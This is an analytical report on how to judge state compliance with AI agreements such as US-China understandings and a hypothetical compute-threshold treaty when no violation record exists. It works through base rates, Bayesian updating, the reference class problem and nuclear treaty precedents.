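# Judging compliance with AI agreements when there is no record of past violations

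## AI agreements in late 2026 and what a base rate does in a compliance judgment

A compliance judgment assesses whether a party is keeping an agreement. Governments have made such judgments about arms control treaties for decades, mostly from partial evidence such as satellite photographs, intercepted messages, unusual inspection readings, and defectors' accounts. This evidence seldom proves anything alone, so an analyst also wants to know how often parties break similar agreements. That frequency is the base rate, and the group of past cases it comes from is the reference class. If three out of a hundred members of a treaty had cheated, an analyst could start with a probability of about 3% for any one member and adjust it as evidence came in.

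AI agreements offer no such starting point, because as of early December 2026 states have agreed on very little about AI that is specific enough to violate. A violation is an act that breaks an agreement, whether or not anyone discovers it.

### What states and companies have agreed

The most prominent commitment is also among the least defined. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement's scope in different ways. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, but he also spoke of "major military actions" and of not launching a "major military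 operation" without a human. The first wording sets a broader rule, because it covers picking one target out of a list, which hardly anyone would call a major operation.

The Chinese account does not help to choose between them. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention an agreement on military decisions. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in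 Miami.

The US-China plan to notify each other of AI incidents is two months older and somewhat more concrete. In September, Bessent described it as a proposal for warnings about incidents that could affect national security. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* reported that it was then unclear which agencies would manage the system or what would trigger an alert. On September 26, both governments announced that they would set up a channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On November 10, Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish it. He also said Washington expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

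The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general) is an arrangement with companies. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), describes the accord, signed on September 29, as a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. No company can have missed that deadline yet because it has not arrived.

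Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The French presidency published the declaration on November 9 (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026), and the Dutch government also posted it (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). It opens with shared interests and the observation that no state, company or international organization can manage the risks alone. The signers promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. Neither the United States nor China signed, so even a long and well-documented history of the Paris Call would reveal little about how those two behave.

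Treaties with a compute threshold, the amount of computation above which rules apply to a training run or data center, exist only as proposals. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint effort by American, Chinese and other scholars, concludes that the available verification mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both sides need further research and testing.

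### Three reasons for an empty record

As of December 2026, no state has been caught violating an agreement with another state on AI training runs. Whether that is good news depends on why the record is empty, and there are three separate reasons.

One explanation for the empty record is that no verified agreement between states is in force. Verification means checking that the parties follow the rules, and no body has the right to do that for large-scale AI. If a state has no obligation to declare its training runs, it breaks no rule by keeping one secret. In this case, we can't infer anything about states' restraint from the empty record, because nothing has tested that restraint.

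Vagueness is a separate problem that better surveillance would not solve. Even an observer who could watch every Chinese and American military operation, and knew exactly what role software played in each, could not count violations of the Shenzhen understanding without first deciding what it means. The observer would have to decide whether it covers every decision or only major operations, and whether a human who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds counts as "involved". A commitment to outside testing "where appropriate" is vague in the same way, because a signer that skips the testing can say it was not appropriate.

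The last reason is that nobody has looked. The incident channel illustrates it best. A government could suffer a serious AI incident, decide to keep it quiet, and leave its counterpart with no way of knowing that there had been anything to report. Here violations might already exist in some number, and the record would look just as it does now. (Companies are a partly separate matter: as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out, some leading firms have already fallen short of their own safety commitments.)

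A base rate is the number of violations divided by the number of occasions on which a party could have broken a clear rule while somebody was in a position to notice. These reasons mostly affect the denominator. Finding no violations across many such occasions is strong evidence that the rate is low. For example, if each party to a treaty had a 5% chance of violating it in any given year, and observers caught every violation, the chance of seeing none in 100 party-years (say, ten states over ten years) would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. An analyst who saw none could reasonably reject 5% as too high.

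The AI record is much closer to "none out of none". Even if both US-China understandings had been clear and binding from the day they were announced, by December 5 the incident channel would have run for 70 days and the military understanding for about 16. With two parties to each, that is less than half of one party-year. A state with a 5% yearly chance of violating would get through half a year without a violation about 97% of the time, and a state with a 50% yearly chance would do so about 70% of the time. Such a short record is therefore little help in distinguishing the two, and vague wording and the absence of anyone checking make it even less useful.

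### An example agreement and one piece of evidence

An agreement with clear terms helps show how a missing base rate affects a compliance judgment. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, imagines a treaty between the United States and China, which this report calls the example agreement. It would prohibit any AI training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips unless the state declares the run in advance and allows monitoring. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and request access when it found discrepancies.

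Daley does not claim that the two governments are about to sign the agreement. His case depends on the assumption that both would rather have warning of each other's progress than be surprised, and he concedes that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to join. The agreement is useful here because it clearly defines a violation as an undeclared training run above the threshold.

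Suppose the agreement is in force and an American analyst receives commercial satellite images of a site in China. The images show a large new building with the power lines and cooling equipment typical of an AI data center, but the site is not listed in China's chip inventory. The analyst has to judge whether China has violated the agreement.

The images show a building but not what goes on inside it, which is the main question. Daley observes that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. It might also be used only for training runs below the threshold. Leaving the site off the inventory could breach the reporting rules, but that is much less serious than a secret frontier model, and Washington would presumably respond to the two differently. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, make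 a similar distinction between procedural and substantive violations. They also rank satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to verification, behind monitoring built into or attached to the chips, and behind whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

The reverse error, missing a real violation, is also possible. A state could carry out a prohibited run inside a known data center, or split it among several firms and countries, and no new building would appear in any photograph.

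### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. The prior is the probability that the analyst gives to a violation before weighing the evidence in the present case, and the posterior is the probability after weighing it. The analyst gets from the prior to the posterior using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is a violation than if there is none.

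The rule is easiest to use with odds in place of probabilities. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9 and 50% becomes 1 to 1. Write V for a violation and E for the evidence. The ordinary form of Bayes' rule gives

P(V | E) = P(E | V) × P(V) / P(E)

and the same formula holds for "no violation". Dividing the first by the second removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is usually the hardest term to estimate. What remains is

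posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

To turn odds back into a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

Suppose a violation would produce a sighting like the one in the images 60% of the time, since some violators would use known sites, and a compliant state would produce one 6% of the time, through a clerical failure or a secret but permitted military project. These percentages are invented for the example, and they give a likelihood ratio of 60 divided by 6, or 10. That is fairly good evidence, and much of what reaches an analyst is weaker. TechSpot describes how American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026, with aircraft already in the air, because an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly suggested that it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons program. The claim was a false alarm, an indication of a violation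 where there was none, and it came from an inaccurate chatbot answer. If a chatbot would produce such a claim about as readily for an innocent ship as for a guilty one, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the claim should leave the odds about where they were.

Three analysts who all use a likelihood ratio of 10 and differ only in their priors reach the following results. The last column shows the same arithmetic as counts in 1,000 hypothetical cases like this one.

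| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior | Violations among the cases that produce such images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 10 to 49 | about 17% | 12 of 71 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 to 9 | about 53% | 60 of 114 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | about 91% | 300 of 330 |

The first analyst should report that China is probably complying and that the building most likely has some other explanation. The second can say little more than that China may or may not be complying. The third should report that a violation is very probable. All three have the same photographs, agree on how strong that evidence is, and have done the arithmetic correctly.

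More evidence would narrow the gap. Suppose a second item of evidence also has a likelihood ratio of 10 and is independent of the images, meaning that an innocent explanation for one would not also explain the other. A whistleblower's account from inside the laboratory might qualify, but a second photograph of the same roof would not. The combined ratio is then 100, and priors of 2%, 10% and 50% become posteriors of about 67%, 92% and 99%. To reach 90%, the analyst who began at 50% needs a total ratio of only 9, while the one who began at 10% needs 81 and the one who began at 2% needs 441. So the prior matters most when the evidence is fairly strong but there is little of it, which an analyst should expect in the early years of an AI agreement. Baker and colleagues judge that chip-level methods, which might eventually give very strong evidence, will probably remain possible to circumvent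 until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

The same formula applies when a search finds nothing. If a violation would produce a sighting 60% of the time and compliance would produce one 6% of the time, then the absence of a sighting has a ratio of 40 to 94, or about 0.43, and a prior of 10% falls to between 4% and 5%. If nobody searched, there would be no sighting whether or not there was a violation, so the ratio is exactly 1, the prior stays at 10%, and the empty record is not evidence of compliance.

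Analysts can also disagree about the likelihood ratio, but they have ways to narrow that disagreement. Daley notes that instruments have detection limits and that false alarms have measurable rates, and he recommends that states test monitoring systems together before they negotiate. In a joint exercise, states could hide a data center and see whether the satellites find it, but this would not show how often Beijing or Washington would choose to cheat.

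This leaves room for dispute, as in the debate Daley recalls over a nuclear test ban. Opponents of the treaty stressed the most favorable assumptions about hiding an explosion in an underground cavity, while supporters stressed how difficult that would be. Both sides were arguing about detection, where geology and engineering set some limits. With an AI agreement, an opponent who wants a finding of noncompliance (a formal decision by a government or other competent body that a party has broken its obligations) can start from a base rate of 50%, and a defender can start from 2%, because there is no record to prove either of them wrong.

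### A missing base rate is different from a neglected one

A related failure is base-rate neglect, in which people have the base rate but ignore it. In the classic demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told subjects that a cab hit someone at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and tests show that the witness identifies each color correctly 80% of the time. Subjects were asked how probable it is that the cab was blue. The likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, and the prior odds are 15 to 85, which gives a posterior of about 41%. The typical answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy with no adjustment for the share of cabs that are blue.

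People can correct base-rate neglect by going back and using the base rate they were given. An analyst judging the example agreement has no such figure, like someone given the cab problem for a city that keeps no register of cabs. Setting a prior without a known base rate is a separate problem.

Still, the cab problem is a warning for this analyst too. Bayes' rule gives the answer of 80% when the prior is 50%, because even odds multiplied by 4 are 4 to 1. Leaving the prior out therefore has the same effect as choosing 50%. An analyst who reasonably declines to guess at a base rate because none exists, and who relies only on the images, will arrive at 91% and may believe that the evidence alone led there. But the analyst has assumed that an undeclared run was as likely as not before anyone had seen a photograph.

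The opposite mistake is to read the empty record as a rate of zero. Prior odds of zero stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio, so an analyst who started there would have to keep denying a violation even after reading training logs that showed one. Few people would defend that position explicitly, but the statement "no state has ever violated an AI agreement" can lead readers to assume it.

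## The reference class problem and the conditions for borrowing a violation rate

An analyst who has no compliance record for AI agreements can borrow a violation rate from another kind of agreement. But any agreement can be grouped with past cases in many ways, and the groups have different violation rates, so the borrowed rate depends on which group the analyst chooses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

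### One agreement, many classes

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every individual has countless properties, and so belongs to countless classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis, and he asked whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go. Both figures could be correct, but they support opposite answers.

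The example agreement between the United States and China fits at least five classes.

| Reference class | What it shares with the example agreement | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control treaties | Each party gives up a military option in return for the same restraint from others | Most of these treaties limit weapons, which have little civilian use |
| Treaties between rival great powers | Both parties can build what the treaty restricts, and each fears the other | Nearly all the modern cases are between Washington and Moscow |
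| Agreements on dual-use technology (technology with civilian and military uses) | The same equipment serves permitted and prohibited work | Many members have little capacity to break the rules |
| Commitments without inspection | Monitoring may be easy to evade in the early years | Nobody knows how many violations went unseen |
| One state's own treaty history | The same government makes the decision | The record is short and covers other subjects, often under other leaders |

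Suppose 4% of the parties in one of these classes cheated and 30% in another (both figures are invented). Satellite images with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the first figure to about 29% and the second to about 81%. An official who wants to accuse China and one who wants to defend it could each start from a real historical frequency.

Lawyers routinely choose reference classes that favor their side, according to *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009). In the paper's example, a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill raised her risk. She will compare herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the company will point out that she smokes. Both sides avoid absurd classes, which a jury would reject, but the jury's intuition is of little help in choosing between plausible ones.

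Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem arise for all the main interpretations of probability, not only frequentism, so an analyst can't avoid it simply by treating probability as a degree of belief. A propensity, for example, is the tendency of a certain type of setup to produce an outcome, and somebody has to specify the type. Some theories escape the problem, such as the view that any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, but they give an analyst no reason to prefer an estimate of 2% to one of 50%. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. An analyst could then say how likely China is to cheat only under a stated condition, for instance that the agreement is an arms treaty between rivals. He concedes that the analyst must still decide which condition to use.

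In a similar exchange in medicine, the philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that this misses the hard part, deciding what objective considerations should shape the belief.

### Narrow classes and small numbers

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, proposed using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". A narrow class contains cases that closely resemble the present one, but reliable statistics need many cases, and an analyst of AI agreements soon has to choose between close resemblance and a large sample.

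The reference class shrinks quickly when past cases must resemble the example agreement, as the arms control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden shows. The database covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counts 61 mechanisms in agreements that, like the example, have two parties. In 58 of those, the parties inspect each other directly, whereas the example agreement also relies on a jointly governed secretariat. The other three mechanisms may come from fewer than three treaties, and none remain if the parties must also be the United States and China.

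Even a reference class of 20 cases gives only a rough violation rate. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a surveillance video in which 18 of 20 cars run a red light. The observed rate is 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 70% to 97%. If 180 of 200 cars ran the light, the interval would run from about 85% to 93%.

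Cheng proposes treating the choice of class like the choice of a curve to fit through data points. A very narrow class resembles a curve that bends to pass through every point, because it reflects accidents of the few cases in it and predicts new ones badly. A very broad class ignores real differences between cases. Statisticians have criteria for scoring this trade-off, and Cheng suggests that courts use them to compare the classes that the two sides propose. He claims only to find the better of those two classes, which is all that a court needs.

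Franklin prefers to find out which features correlate with the outcome and use the class of cases that share all of them. He discusses the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian who smuggled heroin through New York's Kennedy Airport. To estimate how much heroin Shonubi had carried on seven earlier trips, the court used the average amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but it was reasonable to assume that his job was unrelated to how much heroin he carried.

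The method is hard to apply when the class with all the relevant features is too small or empty. The analyst then has to combine broader, overlapping classes, and Franklin calls the problem of how to combine them "unsolved". If 99% of Texans are millionaires and only 1% of philosophers are, we cannot tell from these figures how likely a Texan philosopher is to be a millionaire. An analyst who knew the violation rates for arms treaties and for dual-use agreements, but had no cases that were both, would have the same problem.

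*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) offers a solution for people who make many predictions. If two statistical models disagree about a large number of hospital patients, those patients form a reference class of their own. Their outcomes will count against at least one of the models, which its makers can then correct. But the procedure does not settle what to predict for any single patient, and judging compliance with one agreement between two states is much more like predicting one patient's outcome than predicting outcomes for many.

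The analyst can still choose a class openly and calculate from it. *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) defends the use of this practice in court against the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo. It accepts that reference class problems are everywhere, but denies that a formal analysis has to assume a single correct class. An expert witness can select a class by judgment, and a judge or jury can use the analysis as an aid.

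### What the treaty data record

Cheng's criteria and Franklin's correlations both require a table of past agreements with a column for the outcome, which here is whether a party broke the agreement. The published analyses of the Alva Myrdal Centre data describe many other columns, such as the number of parties, the type of inspector and the level of access. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores the intensity of verification in 31 agreements using six such features, none of which measures violations. The six are the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections are automatic, provisions on satellites and other national surveillance, and the phases that verification covers.

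The other two analyses do not report violations either. Chennery and colleagues find that institutions conduct 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they account for only 21% of all mechanisms. That is useful to someone designing an inspectorate, but it does not show who cheated. All three analyses came out of a short research sprint held in April 2026 to draw lessons for designing AI agreements.

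An analyst can therefore use the database to find treaties similar in design to the example agreement, but must look elsewhere to learn how their parties behaved. Deciding which treaties are most similar also takes judgment. Miars and colleagues built a tool that lets users change the weight of each feature, which changes the ranking of treaties, so two analysts who choose different weights could reasonably pick different treaties as the closest match.

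### Four conditions for carrying a rate over

Some datasets record violations, usually for a single treaty or group of treaties. A rate from one of them applies to the example agreement only if "violation" means the same thing in both. The analyst also has to know how many parties could have violated and how likely a violation was to be discovered. The parties must also have had similar incentives, and those incentives must stay fairly stable over time.

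A violation rate depends on what counts as a violation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, list several ships as evidence of cheating on the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, but the United States justified the difference by a clause that allowed extra weight for protection against air and submarine attack. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, and Japan kept many of its violations secret. The battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than announced, but it does not belong on the list because Japan had left the treaty before construction began in 1937. For the example agreement, a rate that includes disputes over clauses and late paperwork would exaggerate the risk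 of a secret training run.

The number of parties at risk of violating an agreement can be much smaller than the number of members. More than 90 states belong to the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor, but only a handful of them have nuclear weapons. Dividing violations by the full membership would greatly exaggerate how often the treaty has been tested. If a hundred states joined an agreement on very large training runs, most of them would also lack the chips to break it, so their compliance would be no evidence that the United States or China would comply.

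Detection differs just as much from one field to another. In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow points out that violations of trade agreements are easier to discover because companies hurt by an illegal trade barrier complain to their governments. Secret weapons programs seldom produce such complaints. Downs and colleagues cite the scholar Robert Kaufman as saying that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations of the naval treaty. An American analyst at the time who counted only the known violations would have counted fewer than half of them.

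Incentives to comply vary with the type of agreement. Kaplow separates agreements in which each state's willingness to comply depends on what the others do from those in which it does not. A state that learns of a rival's secret weapons has a reason to build its own, but a government that mistreats its citizens gives other governments no direct reason to do so. A violation rate from human rights treaties is therefore a poor guide to an arms agreement, even if the wording and monitoring are similar.

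The same mechanism makes violation rates unstable. Kaplow tested it on violations of the nuclear nonproliferation regime and found strong support for the idea that a bad compliance record encourages further cheating and a good one discourages it. If so, the probability of a violation changes with the record of past compliance. The effect could be especially strong in a two-party agreement, where each side has only one partner to watch.

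AI also develops so quickly that even a violation rate from the agreement's own first years could mislead an analyst about its later ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast AI with chemical weapons, which have changed so little that inspection protocols from 1997 still largely hold. They put the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, so a ten-year compliance record would span 5 to 20 cycles. A compute threshold that initially covers a few exceptional training runs could cover routine commercial ones several years later. Or developers might learn to reach the same capability with much less computation and have no reason to cross the threshold.

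### Selection into treaties

Even a carefully measured violation rate can mislead, because states choose which treaties to join. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the early 1990s that states generally comply with their agreements for reasons that have little to do with punishment. They usually attribute noncompliance to vague terms, a lack of administrative capacity, or social and economic changes beyond governments' control. They recommend clearer information, technical help and better ways to settle disputes. If they are right, an analyst should start from a low probability of deliberate cheating.

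Downs and colleagues accept that violations are infrequent, but they dispute the conclusion others draw from this. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have harmed the local orchestras. She counts mistakes at concerts, finds no more than in a district without cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States can avoid violations in a similar way, by negotiating treaties that require little of them.

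In their terms, the important factor is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The US-Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels and let Moscow finish those it was building. Its successor, SALT II, cut the number of launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Both agreements closely matched what the two militaries already planned, so neither side had much to gain by cheating.

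Downs and colleagues use a simple model of tariffs to show why depth matters. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so longer punishment is needed to deter cheating. Two periods of retaliation are enough for a 5% cut, but even with permanent retaliation, the countries cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate how countries with a good record under shallow treaties could still cheat often under a deep one.

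Some deep treaties fit this argument less well. The 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles and the later START treaty on strategic weapons required large cuts, and Downs and colleagues concede that such agreements may have needed little enforcement. They also suspect that the cuts look deeper than they were, because the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons was collapsing.

The effect of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty could be tested statistically. States that accept it promise to leave payments for trade and other current transactions unrestricted. In yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in 350 of 1,354 cases (26%) and nonsignatories in 1,326 of 1,746 (76%). Despite this large gap, von Stein (2005) concluded in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that the commitment had little effect of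 its own, after adjusting for selection, including causes that the data do not capture. She found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF itself encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government that plans to comply will sign, and its promise gives it a reason to keep complying when circumstances change. It may even remove its restrictions early because it intends to sign, so the treaty influences it before the signature. Simmons had earlier estimated that Article VIII reduced the probability of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points, compared with 13 in von Stein's model. Simmons and Hopkins found that selection accounted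 for only about 4 points of that difference and other modeling choices for the rest. When they compared signatories with similar nonsignatories, they again found an effect close to the original one. They also showed that von Stein's model breaks a technical requirement for reliable estimates, so its precise figure deserves little weight, although restrictions still clearly fall before signing in the full data.

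An analyst can set a prior without settling the dispute over whether signing makes a state comply, because the prior depends only on how often states that signed commit violations. For Article VIII, that frequency is 26% a year if every restriction counts as a violation. It is the same whether the treaty restrained its members or merely attracted states that were already willing to comply. The figure is misleading only if the new agreement selects its members differently or has more demanding terms.

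The depth of the example agreement would depend mainly on where the two governments set the threshold and what they wanted to hide. If the threshold were above any run that either side planned, the agreement would resemble the missile freeze of 1972, and records from shallow treaties would be a reasonable guide. If it were low enough to force both to reveal secret military projects, the agreement would be much deeper, and a violation rate from shallow treaties would probably be too low. But a demanding agreement might also deter states that intend to cheat from joining, which would lower the violation rate. Diplomatic pressure could weaken this effect, since a state that signs to avoid sanctions may have little intention of complying.

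### The nuclear analogy

Many proposals for AI governance, especially those about catastrophic risks, take nuclear treaties as their model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, along with criticism of such comparisons. Critics point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, that it advances quickly, and that states do not share a view of its dangers as they did after Hiroshima.

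The comparison with nuclear inspections is particularly weak on monitoring. AI chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Once a trained model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) are released, others can copy them, which is impossible with nuclear material. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that inspectors would often have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of checking whether a substance is present. The people best able to make that judgment may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year at AI companies, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for international weapons inspectors. A detection probability from nuclear inspections could therefore be much too high for AI.

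Hatz nevertheless defends the analogy. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples of failed policies, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Differences can also be instructive by showing that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Policymakers already make the comparison, so researchers have good reason to examine it.

Borrowing a violation rate requires the two fields to be closely alike, though Hatz stresses that these other uses do not. An analyst can list ways a state might hide a data center by studying how states concealed nuclear facilities, without assuming that states would try to hide data centers as often.

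## Nuclear treaties as a source of priors

Nuclear treaties have a longer record of inspection than any other kind of arms control, so many analysts would look there first for a violation rate. That record yields rates from a fraction of 1% to more than 50%, depending on which cases an analyst counts as violations and what they divide by.

### Three counts under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. These other members must declare their nuclear material and accept safeguards, which are inspections and bookkeeping checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If the IAEA's board of 35 governments finds a state in noncompliance, the agency's statute requires the board to report that state to the UN Security Council.

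In *IAEA safeguards*, Carlson (2022) counts six states that the agency has reported: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011). In *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, Findlay (2016) counts eight significant cases because he includes South Korea and Egypt, where a single report satisfied the board. He adds that most observers regard only five of the eight as serious.

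Kaplow ignores formal findings and counts the members that had an active weapons program while they belonged to the treaty, which gives nine between 1968 and 2010. His list is longer than the other two but doesn't include all of their cases. Egypt, one of Findlay's cases, has no weapons program in Kaplow's data. Yugoslavia and Taiwan had programs but appear on neither list of IAEA cases.

The table divides these counts by three denominators. The last column takes each resulting rate as the prior for the example agreement and updates it on the satellite images with a likelihood ratio of 10.

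| Numerator | Denominator | Rate | Posterior after the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 states reported for noncompliance (Carlson) | 187 NPT members | 3.2% | about 25% |
| 8 significant cases (Findlay) | 187 NPT members | 4.3% | about 31% |
| 9 members with a weapons program (Kaplow) | 187 NPT members | 4.8% | about 34% |
| 9 members with a weapons program | 16 states with a weapons program, inside or outside the treaty | 56% | about 93% |
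| 9 members with a weapons program | 5,662 member-years | 0.16% a year | about 1.6% |

The figure of 187 is the highest membership in Kaplow's data, which end in 2010. It may include the five permitted nuclear powers, but removing them would raise the rates by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The 16 states and the 5,662 member-years exclude those five.

The posterior in this table depends much more on the choice of denominator than on the choice of numerator. Raising the number of violators from six to nine, by including debatable cases such as Egypt, changes the posterior by only nine percentage points, while changing the denominator from treaty members to states that sought weapons changes it by almost sixty.

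The 56% is the share of weapons-seeking states that were in the treaty, but it can also be misread as the share of treaty members that sought weapons, which is the figure an analyst wants. The denominator includes states such as India and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT and so had no obligation under it to break. If they are removed, the rate becomes nine out of nine, because every member that sought weapons is a violator by Kaplow's definition. Estimating how often members violate the treaty requires also counting the members that didn't seek weapons.

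A better class would contain the members that had some interest in nuclear weapons and the means to build them, including those that held back. Nobody has a complete list, but Kaplow names ten prominent states that were considering or pursuing weapons in the 1970s. Six of them joined the NPT in that decade: Australia, Iran, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany. He lists three of those six, Iran, South Korea and Taiwan, among the members that went on to develop the beginnings of a weapons capability. This 50% rate is very rough, since it comes from a handful of states chosen because they were prominent, but it suggests that the 5% rate for all members is low mainly because most were never likely to try.

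Another problem is that the rate per member-year gives the chance that a violation begins in a particular year, while an analyst with photographs of an unexplained building wants to know whether a violation is under way. The second probability is higher because weapons programs last for years. Kaplow dates Syria's from 2001 to 2007 and Libya's from 1970 to 2003. If the nine programs had run for an average of ten years (an invented figure) under the treaty, members would have been in violation in about 1.6% of member-years, and the photographs would raise the probability of a violation from that level to about 14%.

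### What it takes to produce a finding

Carlson points out that governments have never agreed on what "noncompliance" means. He takes it to mean a material breach, a violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the board can report a state if inspectors are "not able to verify" that no nuclear material was diverted, so the agency doesn't have to prove that the state put material into a bomb. Carlson argues that the board should still have enough evidence to think diversion more likely than not. Even by that standard, some findings could be mistaken, and a violation rate calculated from them would include those false alarms.

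Errors in the other direction are easier to document. In 2003 the agency's staff established that Iran had carried out secret nuclear work. According to Findlay, the United States wanted the agency to use the word "non-compliance" so that the case would go to the Security Council, while Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and preferred to wait. The agency's lawyers told its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, that he could choose his wording, and he wrote "breaches" instead. The board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. An analyst counting formal findings in 2004 would have classed Iran as compliant.

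The next finding of noncompliance took even longer. Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reports that Iran did not tell the agency about its underground enrichment plant at Fordow until September 2009. The board called this "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations but made no finding. From 2019 the agency reported uranium particles at three places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. The board passed several resolutions from June 2020 onward, again without a finding. On June 12, 2025, it declared that Iran's failure to cooperate fully with the investigation constituted noncompliance.

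This second finding against Iran does not change the number of states, which is six by Carlson's count and nine by Kaplow's. It raises the number of findings from six to seven, if we count one earlier finding for each of Carlson's states. That total needs care, because Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) places the finding in June 2026. The board passed a resolution that month, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it contained no new finding.

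The 2025 finding was also based on a failure to explain and cooperate, not proof of a weapons program. The example agreement could easily have a similar rule. If China refused to let the secretariat visit the unlisted building, that refusal might justify a finding of noncompliance whether or not anyone had trained a model inside. A prior based on such findings would then be too high for judging whether China had carried out a secret training run.

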